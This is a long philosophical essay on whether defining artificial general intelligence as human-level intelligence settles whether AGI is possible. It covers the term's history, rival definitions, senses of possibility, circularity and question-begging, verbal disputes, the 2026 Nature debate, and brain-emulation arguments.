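# Defining AGI as human-level intelligence, and whether the definition decides if AGI is possible

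## What people mean by AGI, and what it means to call it possible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with broad competence. Researchers call a program that plays superb chess but can do nothing else "narrow AI". Beyond that, they disagree about how broad the competence must be, how good it must be, and whether it matters how the system acquires it. The most common way to make the definition more specific is to define AGI as machine intelligence at human level. One objection is that this definition settles whether AGI is possible before anyone has examined a machine, either because humans already prove that the level is attainable or because the human standard excludes machines from the start.

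A dispute from 2026 shows how much the answer can depend on the definition. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the title question of their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The team (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) wrote that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems now exist, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports. They assess AI against three increasingly demanding levels, which Johnson lists in a summary for the University of California. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second requires olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. The team holds that the best language models have reached the first two.

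Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) have revised *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* to answer Chen and colleagues' *Nature* piece. Both sides accept that nobody can explain in detail how the models acquired their abilities. Chen and colleagues think this gap is harmless because general intelligence should be judged by performance, not mechanism. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that a field that cannot explain its systems' capabilities has no principled basis for directing its next decade of research, and that a collection of tests cannot support a claim about general intelligence.

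This disagreement is partly about evidence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu doubt that the rungs all measure the same property, and better tests could bear on that. But even if the two sides agreed on every score and every detail of what goes on inside the model, Chen and colleagues could still call it AGI and their critics could still refuse, without either side being mistaken about the system. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, makes a different objection to the *Nature* argument. He writes that benchmarks test specific capabilities under controlled conditions, and that people who equate AGI with high scores have lost the generality central to the original definitions. Those definitions do stress generality, but they agree much less on the place of humans in the standard.

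### Where the term came from, and how "human-level" joined it

People were trying to build human-level machines before the term AGI existed. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a study of the value judgements in AGI definitions, traces the pursuit back to at least the Dartmouth conference proposal of 1955. The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Designers could copy the brain but did not have to, and the systems did not need to be "conscious", as long as they could do human jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning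 a battle. He expected real systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to bypass human equivalence.

The phrase spread from a separate coinage. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other options less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and it already had a meaning in philosophy, where it concerns whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The new name also recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. The book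 appeared as Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial general intelligence* (2007). Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after adopting the term.

The early texts disagree about whether humans set the standard for general intelligence. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book, describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". The book's editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, make more use of the human comparison in their opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. They want a system that solves problems in any domain "in the same sense that a human can", but concede that their list of requirements may be "a little too anthropomorphic". Goertzel (2007) remarked that mainstream AI conferences had begun to hold workshops on "human level intelligence", and said that he did not like the term.

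He lost that argument. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), by Sam Adams and colleagues, opens with the words "human-level artificial general intelligence (henceforth, AGI)", which merges the two labels. Goertzel himself, in the survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), describes the field's goal as general intelligence "comparable to, and ultimately perhaps greater than, that of human beings". The motives seem to have been practical, since people are the least disputed example of general intelligence and a roadmap needs a defined goal. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note, Adams's team offered its requirements only as "a convenient point of departure for discussion and collaboration". Researchers adopted the human standard because it was convenient, without first showing that general intelligence begins at the human level.

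### Five families of definition

The most familiar definitions of AGI are now based on human-level performance. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the usual definition, a hypothetical system at least as capable as humans on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". How demanding this definition is depends heavily on the comparator, the person or group whose performance sets the standard. People use "human-level" both for matching the median adult and for matching the best expert in every field.

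Definitions based on *human-like process* depend on how a system works internally. Subasioglu and Subasioglu seek "thinking in the manner in which humans think" and break this down into architectural requirements such as "embodied sensory fusion", which roughly means combining several senses into one picture of the world. Other writers who take this approach require consciousness or genuine understanding, but Subasioglu and Subasioglu deliberately leave these out because nobody can measure either.

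AGI can be defined by competence across environments, without reference to humans. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, quotes a definition that Goertzel favours: "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources". (Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned a related idea into a mathematical measure.) MIRI links the definition to transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned in one domain to another. Its hypothetical example of something that would not count as AGI is a system in which a team has bundled many of the best narrow programs.

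That bundle might do rather well under a definition by *share of tasks done*. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, which measures progress as "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", meaning the jobs humans ordinarily do. The fraction doesn't show whether the machines use one general ability or a thousand special ones. Definitions by *economic work* narrow the list to what people pay for, as in the phrase "most economically valuable work" from the charter of the AI company OpenAI. These last two families overlap, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues file Nilsson's test under economic value.

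### Human-level and human-like

Writers often use "human-level" and "human-like" interchangeably. A human-level system performs as well as people do, by whatever process, while a human-like system works the way people do, however well it performs. Subasioglu and Subasioglu call the two properties logically independent, and older technology supports this. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far better than a person, but by a very different process. ACT-R, a software framework that models human psychology, is human-like but not clearly human-level. Pennachin and Goertzel say that it is excellent for modelling how people perform narrow, simple tasks, but that many researchers doubt it has what large-scale creative thought requires.

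The same confusion affects the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Pennachin and Goertzel regard passing the test as sufficient but not necessary for general intelligence. A machine without a human body could hardly chat convincingly about having the flu, but that wouldn't be a good reason to call it unintelligent.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu give two arguments for defining AGI by human-like process rather than by performance. The first is that performance scores mix up capacity with exposure. No one thinks an adult unintelligent for knowing nothing about a subject she has never encountered, yet a model may fail a test for that reason, or pass it because the answers were in its training data. This is a serious objection to existing tests, but a weaker one to defining AGI by performance, since a test of how quickly a system masters unfamiliar material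 would also be a test of performance. Their second argument, which they consider the main one, is that a performance definition gives no guidance about what to build. That seems to demand too much of a definition, because one can define a bridge by what it carries and where without explaining how to build it.

If the definition of AGI requires human-like processes, it also prevents anyone from discovering a different route to AGI. Researchers can investigate whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues set out one possible argument for leaving process out of the definition, based on the principle that "settling open-ended empirical questions through definitions is bad epistemic practice".

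### Reporting a meaning, choosing one, testing for one

A *descriptive* definition reports how people use a word, and it can be wrong about that. A *stipulative* definition states how an author will use the word. It can't be false, but it can be useless, or mislead readers who slip back into the ordinary sense. METR's briefing gives one of each. It reports the common definition, roughly AI that matches humans on most cognitive tasks, and then stipulates that AGI will mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take months. A system could meet the first definition and fall well short of the second.

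An *operational* definition names the test or measurement that decides whether the word applies. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a test in which the machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. Two people who accept the test can settle whether a machine qualifies by running it. But making coffee is not what anybody means by general intelligence, so the test is only as good as the reasons for thinking that a machine needs that broader ability to pass it.

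If the definitions of AGI were all stipulations, the dispute over the *Nature* article might be only about words. Subasioglu and Subasioglu, who call their own definition "a stipulation", suspect that rival camps are using the same word but answering different questions. Wang and Goertzel, by contrast, in their introduction to a later volume on the foundations of the field, treat the precise definition of AGI as part of the field's subject matter. Chemists similarly changed their definition of an acid as they learned more about acids. On this view, a definition of AGI can be better or worse at picking out something real, even if its author is free to choose the words.

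### Four senses of "possible"

Something is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction. A flying pig is logically possible, but a married bachelor is not. A machine that does what only non-machines can do is also logically impossible, so no amount of engineering could produce one.

Something is *physically possible* if the laws of nature permit it. Pennachin and Goertzel used this sense when they complained that AGI research had gained a reputation like that of work on perpetual motion. They replied that well-established physics rules out perpetual motion machines, whereas AGI "appears by all known science to be quite possible" and is "merely an engineering problem". Strictly, this means that there is no known obstacle to AGI.

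*Computational feasibility* is a stricter requirement. A procedure may break no law of nature and still need more time or memory than anyone could supply. Checking every subset of 300 objects takes 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The time needed to check every subset grows exponentially. This distinction matters for AGI because, as Pennachin and Goertzel note, theorists had already defined "impractical algorithms that are provably known to achieve general intelligence". Such a proof shows that the idea is coherent, but not that anyone could build a machine to finish the computation.

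In the most demanding sense, "possible" means *achievable with present methods and budgets*. METR reports that some researchers believe a few more years of scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power) will produce AGI, while others believe it needs fundamentally new approaches. Both groups can agree that AGI is physically possible.

"AGI is possible" can mean that physics allows such a system or that engineers can build one with current methods and money. No laboratory could have built one in 1997, but Gubrud thought AGI might arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century, partly because simple extrapolation suggested that computers would overtake brains, cost for cost, in that time. If he was right, AGI was already physically possible in 1997, even though engineers could not yet build it.

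Whatever engineers can build today is also feasible, consistent with physical law and free of contradiction, but something can meet the later conditions in this list without meeting the earlier ones. A limit found in today's language models therefore tells us only about present methods, and the fact that no law of physics forbids AGI doesn't show that anyone could afford to build it. Whether AGI is possible also depends on how it is defined. Goertzel, after a career spent promoting AGI, wrote that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", which contradicts his support for AGI only if "general" means total.

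### Circular definitions and question-begging arguments

People who call a definition of AGI circular may have either of two faults in mind. One is that the definition explains a word in terms of itself. Suppose a customer asks what an antique is, and the dealer answers that it is the kind of thing antique dealers sell. Asked what an antique dealer is, he says it is someone who sells antiques. A customer who did not already know the word would learn nothing from these answers. The dealer has not, however, claimed that any particular chair is an antique.

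Now suppose everyone accepts that an antique is an object more than a hundred years old. The customer doubts that one chair qualifies, and the dealer replies that it must, since everything in his shop is an antique. The definition is sound, but the argument begs the question, because "everything in his shop" includes the chair and so the premise assumes what the customer doubts. The argument gives her no reason to change her mind, though this fault is easy to miss because the reasoning is valid.

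Both faults turn up in writing about intelligence. A century ago the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list circularity among the standing criticisms of attempts to quantify human intelligence, since researchers can validate the measurements only by appeal to more intelligence tests. A loaded word can beg the question even when no definition is at fault. Subasioglu and Subasioglu admit that "mimicry", a word in their title, does this. Calling a model's behaviour mimicry presupposes that it is nothing more than imitation, which is a large part of what they want to establish. They try to fix the problem by narrowing the word, so that a system mimics a capacity when it shows the outward signs without the mechanism that the capacity ordinarily requires. This may not work, because someone who thinks, with Chen and colleagues,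 that performance settles the matter will not grant that the capacity requires any particular mechanism.

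## Checking whether a definition already contains the answer

The antique dealer's trick is easy to spot once someone writes his argument down. Arguments about AGI are harder to inspect because the term implies a standard without stating it, and readers interpret it differently. A five-step check makes the standard explicit.

1. Write the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion.
2. Replace "AGI" with its definition wherever it occurs.
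3. State the claim that remains.
4. Find the premise that supplies information about machines, and ask what supports it.
5. Run the same argument on humans.

The shortest argument that AGI is possible has two premises: AGI is machine intelligence at human level, and humans have intelligence at human level. If we replace "AGI" with its definition, the conclusion becomes "machine intelligence at human level is possible". Neither premise gives any information about machines, since the first defines a word and the second is about people, so the argument is incomplete. Adding the premise that machines can do whatever humans can do would complete it, but sceptics doubt this premise, and it needs support from outside the definition.

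Applying the argument to humans is most useful when someone argues that AGI is impossible. Suppose a critic says that machines aren't intelligent because their past has shaped every response they give. Upbringing and experience shape people's responses too, so the critic must either drop the objection or explain why it applies only to machines.

### The definition in symbols

Let *T* be a list of tasks, *h*(*t*) the human score on task *t*, and *m*(*t*) the score of some system *m*. A human-level definition then has this form:

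*m* is an AGI if and only if *m* is an artefact and *m*(*t*) ≥ *h*(*t*) for every task *t* in *T*.

Humans trivially meet the score condition, because *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(*t*) is always true, but they never meet the artefact condition, because they are not built. An AGI has to meet both. If people score 70 on a task, a score of 70 is attainable, but it is still an open question whether an artefact can attain it.

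Even the trivial claim that humans meet the condition depends on which humans set *h*(*t*). If *h*(*t*) is the average adult's score, many adults fall short of it on some tasks. If it is the score of the best human at each task, no person has ever met the condition, because the world's best chess player is not also its best translator and its best surgeon. Anyone who cites humans as proof that the level is attainable should therefore specify which humans they mean.

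Suppose that *T* contains only chess, translation and mending a leaking tap. People score 50, 70 and 60 on these tasks, and a machine scores 99, 80 and 5. The machine is not an AGI, because it scores lower than people on mending the tap. Nobody could have worked that out from the definition alone, since a score of 65 on that task would have made the machine an AGI. A reasonable test of whether a definition leaves the question open is whether results that we can't rule out in advance could make the answer either yes or no.

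Under this definition, AGI is logically possible if people can do every task in *T* by exchanging a limited amount of text. A large enough look-up table, storing a suitable reply to everything anyone could type, would then meet the score condition. The philosopher Tim Maudlin revives this old example in a comment at Daily Nous on the *Nature* article. He grants that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so the example doesn't show that anyone could build one. He uses it to argue that intelligence cannot be just a matter of producing the right outputs, because nobody would call the table intelligent. If he is right, the definition is inaccurate because it doesn't match the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", but that doesn't make it circular.

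### Eliminability and conservativeness

Logicians have two classical requirements for a stipulative definition, eliminability and conservativeness (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Definitions*, 2008), and both bear on the charge of circularity. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Definitions* credits the logician Gottlob Frege with applying both in 1879.

A definition adds a new term to a language *L*, producing a larger language *L*⁺. *Eliminability* requires that every sentence of *L*⁺ be provably equivalent to some sentence of *L*, so that the new term can always be replaced. *Conservativeness* requires that any sentence of *L* provable in *L*⁺ was already provable in *L*. We shouldn't be able to learn anything new about, say, the moon by stipulating what a word means. The encyclopedia defines a "raimex" as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. From this definition we can be certain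 that raimexes are rational, but we can't tell whether any exist.

The human-level definition meets both requirements, provided we can describe the tasks and scores without using the term "AGI". "AGI is possible" becomes "some artefact could score at least *h*(*t*) on every task in *T*", so the definition avoids the circularity of the dealer's. Because this sentence uses only terms we had before the definition, the definition cannot help anyone prove or disprove it. The simplest form of the charge is therefore false: defining AGI as human-level does not make it possible by definition. If someone seems to have derived the possibility of AGI from the definition, they must also have used another premise.

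A careless definition can break the conservativeness rule. Suppose an author writes, "Let Robin be the first artefact to match people on every task in *T*." In standard logic every name refers to something, so the definition would imply that such an artefact exists. That is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows a name to be defined this way only after a proof that exactly one thing fits the description. Defining the predicate "is an AGI" requires no such proof, because a predicate may be true of nothing. Ordinary usage blurs the difference, since people write "AGI" without an article, like a name, and ask when it will arrive, which assumes that it will.

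A term can also appear in its own definition without making the definition faulty. Mathematicians define powers with two rules, *m*⁰ = 1 and *m*ⁿ⁺¹ = *m*ⁿ × *m*. The second rule defines one power using another, but each replacement lowers the exponent until no powers are left to explain. For example, 2³ becomes 2² × 2, then 2¹ × 2 × 2, then 2⁰ × 2 × 2 × 2, which is 8. Replacing "antique" with "what antique dealers sell" always leaves another "antique" to explain. A theorist could similarly explain an intelligent system as an arrangement of less intelligent parts, provided that the explanation ends with parts that need no intelligence.

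But a definition can meet both requirements and still be useless for debate. Suppose an author defines AGI as a machine that does what only non-machines can do. This definition meets both requirements because the description was contradictory before anyone gave it a name. The author has simply chosen a question that everyone could already answer. The charge of circularity is much more plausible as an objection to this kind of choice.

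The conservativeness rule also applies only to definitions that stipulate a meaning, not to those that report a discovery, as a chemist's definition may. Someone who claims to have discovered that intelligence is an activity of living tissue may infer that no computer is intelligent, but they need evidence for the claim.

### If the brain is a machine

The charge is strongest when readers already believe that the brain is a machine and that people could in principle build another machine to do the same things. From a human-level definition, these readers can infer in one step that AGI is possible. They could not do so as easily if AGI had to score twice as high as people or succeed at every possible task. The human level is special because we know that something physical has reached it. The definition therefore leaves these readers almost nothing to dispute except what it would take to build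 the machine and when that could happen.

I think this is a good reason to be dissatisfied with the definition, but it doesn't make the definition circular. The belief about brains is a substantive claim that needs its own defence. People who reject it can accept the same definition without contradicting themselves, so the definition doesn't decide whether AGI is possible. These readers need a more specific question, such as whether a human-level artefact is feasible to compute or achievable with present methods.

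Defining AGI as *any machine* that performs at human level does settle the question, though, if brains are machines. Every ordinary adult's brain is then an AGI, and AGI has existed for as long as people have. Applying the check to humans shows the mistake, because they now meet the whole definition. For someone who accepts that brains are machines, the question stays open only if AGI must also be an artefact.

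### How a "no" gets built in

The most direct way to guarantee that machines fail is to require something that only humans can have. Few authors do this openly, but a requirement can have nearly the same effect without mentioning humans. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* replying to Chen and colleagues, Vannacci (2026) says that it is a mistake to treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. Our concept of intelligence comes from people, and nobody fully understands how their minds work. Engineers, however, designed language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without appealing to understanding. He does not say that AGI is impossible, but he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its cognitive behaviour.

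On this standard, a machine's chances get worse as its engineers learn more about it, and a machine they understood completely would fail no matter what it could do. People would fail too if neuroscientists completely explained how brains produce behaviour. Vannacci says that no alternative explanation is needed in the human case, which may be meant to exempt people. But then the requirement applies only to machines, and the exemption produces the "no". The standard also has a factual problem, because engineers can know that they trained a model to predict tokens without knowing how it does so.

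Maudlin makes better use of the same facts at Daily Nous, where he compares judging intelligence to judging whether a piece of fruit was grown. In a grocery store a quick look is usually enough, but a shopper who knows that people have been making convincing imitations should look harder. A system's origin is then evidence to weigh with everything else about what the system is. This makes it harder to establish that a machine is intelligent, but it doesn't make machine intelligence impossible by definition.

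A definition can also come to rule out AGI over decades, because people stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines acquire it. This pattern is known as the AI effect. People usually credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes a similar observation to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that people downgrade such tasks to mere mechanical abilities to preserve human distinctiveness. The magazine's example is chess, which had been a proxy for thinking but seemed less important once IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

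Taken literally, Tesler's remark would define intelligence as the human abilities that machines don't yet have. No machine could then have any intelligence, whatever engineers built. But Kasparov's chess would also have stopped being intelligent in 1997, and people would have no intelligence left once machines could do everything people can.

There can be good reasons to abandon a test. People regarded chess as a sign of general thinking because they assumed that nobody could play so well without it. Deep Blue played that well and was narrow AI, which was a good reason to conclude that the assumption was wrong. Abandoning a test is suspect when the only reason is that a machine passed it. Scientific American goes further and says that the concept of AGI emerged because people kept raising the standard. The early history offers little support for this claim, since Gubrud was writing about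 arms races and Goertzel wanted a title for his book.

The same device can also produce a "yes". The machine in my three-task example failed only at mending the tap. Someone who decides that manual work isn't a matter of intelligence can delete that task, and the machine becomes an AGI without improving at anything. Deleting chess and translation instead, on the grounds that they are mere calculation, would leave the machine with no successes. Marcus and two co-authors accuse Chen and colleagues of something like the first move, saying that their success "hinge[s] on redefining what AGI has historically meant". The best protection against either move is to choose the tasks before looking at the scores.

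### Barring the contested word

Some disputes remain after this check because the two sides have been using the same word differently. Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once everyone sees that the phrase has two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

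Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what an expression means. His test is to bar the expression and ask them to state, in the remaining words, a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can, and the new disagreement is not also verbal, the original dispute was at least partly about the world. If they cannot, it was probably only about the word. When the parties define AGI differently, they can call one side's version AGI₁ and the other's AGI₂, then check whether they disagree about either.

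The test has an exception, because a few concepts may be so basic that a disagreement involving them can't be stated in other words. Chalmers gives the example of a language whose only moral term is "good". Barring that word might leave speakers unable to state a real moral dispute. Someone who thinks "understanding" is similarly basic could say the test is unfair to them. But Chalmers expects such cases to be rare in a language as rich as English, so that person would need to argue that "understanding" is one of them.

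Verbal disputes can still matter. Chalmers notes that a great deal can depend on the meaning of a word in laws and contracts. For example, Scientific American reports that under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The panel cannot dismiss the question as merely verbal, because the companies' rights depend on the answer.

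The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that the *Nature* question is largely of this kind. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. The post also criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind superintelligence and film robots. Replacing the term with its definition removes those associations, so there is good reason to do it early.

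### Chen and colleagues' argument

Written as premises, the argument in *Nature* goes roughly like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it has enough breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, where clear cases such as people show what is enough.
2. We infer general intelligence in people from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and the same evidence should count for machines.
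3. The best language models supply this evidence across many fields, often at expert level.
4. Therefore, the best language models have general intelligence.

When the definition replaces the term, the claim is that these models have cognitive abilities of about the same breadth and depth as people's. The third premise contains the information about machines, and Marcus's objection to benchmarks applies to that premise. The definition does not guarantee a "yes", because a machine can fail to meet it. Chen and colleagues say that a pocket calculator fails, and the language models of ten years ago would have failed too.

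Kenny Easwaran, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues assume humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. They don't need this assumption for their main comparison. Chen tells Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs (large language models) do too". Someone who doubts that anyone has general intelligence could accept that claim.

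The list of tasks is less secure. Daniel Story points out at Daily Nous that the article starts from an informal definition based on almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as "anthropocentric bias", although the definition was centred on humans. This looks like removing physical tasks from the list to get the desired answer. But Chen and colleagues have an independent reason for leaving out the body. They say that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it answered every question accurately by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his. Will Conner replies in the same discussion that Hawking still had a body, and that an alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. I think Chen and colleagues' reason is good enough to clear them of rigging the list, but they should state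 their conclusion as one about tasks that need no motor skills.

The philosopher Edward Feser makes a more basic objection in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report. He accuses Chen and colleagues of begging questions, partly because he thinks their use of "cognitive" is circular. Presumably, his worry is that if "cognitive" means something like "involving intelligence", then defining general intelligence by cognitive abilities fails eliminability, because replacing "intelligence" with its definition brings the word back.

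Chen and colleagues can avoid this circularity by listing specific abilities. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a passage in which they explain breadth as ability in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. Anyone can describe tests in these fields without using "cognitive" or "intelligent". They could also answer that the charge of circularity doesn't apply because they never offered a strict definition. A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes them as saying that, "rather than stipulating a definition", they triangulate the concept from cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles".

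Feser's complaint can be restated to survive both answers. If "cognitive abilities" means abilities that involve actual thought, then anyone who says language models have them is assuming what Feser denies. If it means the capacity to do tasks for which people use thought, researchers can test whether models have them, but Feser need not accept that doing such tasks amounts to intelligence. Chen and colleagues would be equivocating if they used the weaker meaning to establish the premise and the stronger one to draw the conclusion. Choosing cases raises the same difficulty. Everyone agrees that Einstein was intelligent, but the oracle, which answers accurately when asked and never acts on its own, is a persuasive case only for those who already think that giving accurate answers is enough for intelligence. I think Feser is wrong if he means that the definition is irreparably circular, but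 right that the argument will not persuade anyone who thinks intelligence is more than performance.

Salvaggio uses "circular" for another problem. He says that engineers build language models to produce the outward signs of thought, and that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. This is a fault in the evidence. A student who has memorised last year's exam proves little by passing it, and the remedy is to set a new exam. Salvaggio's objection is therefore strong against a conversation test, because language models learn by imitating human text, and weaker against unpublished problems whose answers an examiner can verify.

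Chalmers's test helps show how much of the dispute remains if nobody may use the words "intelligence", "general" or "AGI". One objection is that language models lack goals of their own. Chen and colleagues, in a passage Conner quotes at Daily Nous, accept that present models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do". They deny only that intelligence requires this, so the two sides seem to agree about the models once the word "intelligence" is barred.

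However, one commenter at Leiter Reports offers a substantive reason for the requirement. The commenter argues that nobody has specified the task in a new and open-ended situation, so a system must work out for itself what is worth doing or wait for a person to choose. This implies that a system that never sets its own goals will do worse than people when nobody tells it what the task is, a prediction both sides can state without the contested words. Another commenter replies that language models already appear to set and track subgoals, and that companies may be withholding greater independence because they want predictable products. Researchers can test whether setting subgoals is enough for open-ended work by putting a system in a situation without assigning it a task.

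## Arguing that AGI is possible because human brains exist

People who think AGI must be possible often point to the brain. The usual thought, as Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) gives it, is that if the brain does something, a machine must surely be able to do it too. Written out, the existence-proof argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains perform at human level.
2. Whatever a brain does, some artefact can also do.
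3. Therefore some artefact can perform at human level, so AGI is possible.

The first line is trivially true if ordinary people meet the standard, so the argument depends entirely on the second line, which I'll call the brain premise.

The brain premise is a stronger claim under some definitions of "artefact" than others. If a brain grown in a laboratory from human cells counts, few people who think brains are physical will object to the premise. But most people who talk about AGI mean a computer running a program, and the existence of brains doesn't show that a computer would be enough for human-level intelligence.

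*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compares AGI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible before people managed it. The comparison is fair, but birds showed only that physics permits flight. An inventor who watched them in 1800 could not have learned from them how to build an engine or worked out when people would fly.

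An obvious objection is that a thing can exist even if there is only one way to make it. Three-hundred-year-old chairs exist, but no factory can produce one by next year. It can produce a copy that is just as comfortable, because comfort depends on the chair's present condition and not on its history. Defenders of the brain premise therefore need human-level performance to be more like comfort than like age. Defining AGI by performance helps them, since it rules out no system because of its origin, but they still have to show that an artefact could perform that well.

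### Emulating a brain

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two arguments that people will build human-level AI, which he defines as AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The first relies on *emulation*, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
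3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

This is a prediction. "Before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are events, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the system, that would stop people from using a capacity they have. The existence-proof argument requires only possibility, so for that purpose "will" can be replaced with "could" throughout.

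Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ appears to be a machine, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. He supports the claim about emulation by arguing that we can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, and that simulating all of a machine's microscopic processes is one way to emulate it. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces behaviour, and for this argument Chalmers counts only behaviour and dispositions to behave as intelligence.

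J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose deny that any computer could match the human mind, and John Searle doubts that an emulation would have a mind at all. Chalmers sets Searle's doubt aside by stipulation. He replies to Penrose that if the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. An artificial system would then still be possible, but Chalmers could no longer claim that an ordinary computer would be enough.

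Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain isn't wholly mechanical. If something nonphysical helps produce our behaviour, and nobody can emulate or create it, human-level AI may be impossible. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way we couldn't emulate. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

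Other critics doubt the timetable. Chalmers answers Arkady Plotnitsky's suggestion that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He allows a century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of neurons and the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". If they were wrong by a thousand years, his prediction would fail, but emulation would still be possible.

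Some commentators worry that an emulation would leave out the body or the culture that human intelligence depends on. Chalmers replies that engineers could give the system a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. Both options would take more resources but don't seem to raise a new difficulty in principle.

### Whether a computer can simulate anything physical

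Computation is a physical process. A person using an abacus and a chip running a flight simulator (examples from Quanta Magazine, 2015) work very differently but obey the same laws of physics. The physicist David Deutsch used this observation to turn an idea about mathematics into one about the physical world.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing conjectured that one idealised computer, the universal Turing machine, can compute everything we would naturally regard as computable. Deutsch (1985) proposed a physical version of this conjecture in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. He proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch counts a simulation as perfect if the computer and the system give the same outputs with the same probabilities whenever their inputs correspond.

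If this principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a universal computer could be programmed to behave like a brain. In an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch concludes that AGI "must be possible" because a program can emulate whatever the laws of physics require objects to do, "given enough time and memory". Conscious Entities remarks that he could simply have pointed to the brain. But the principle, if true, also shows that a general-purpose computer would be enough, which the brain alone doesn't show.

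Deutsch is more cautious in the 1985 paper than in the essay. He calls his principle an empirical claim, and says there would be no contradiction in a world where some physical device computed things that no Turing machine can. He shows that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, but says that whether nature satisfies it "must remain open" until we better understand the universe's possible states and how they change. Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, also treats the principle as an unsolved problem, although he thinks most educated adults in the West believe it, whether they realise it or not.

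The existence-proof argument requires less than Deutsch's principle. It requires only that brains be computable, so a strange result about black holes might refute the principle without affecting the argument. It also requires only an approximate simulation.

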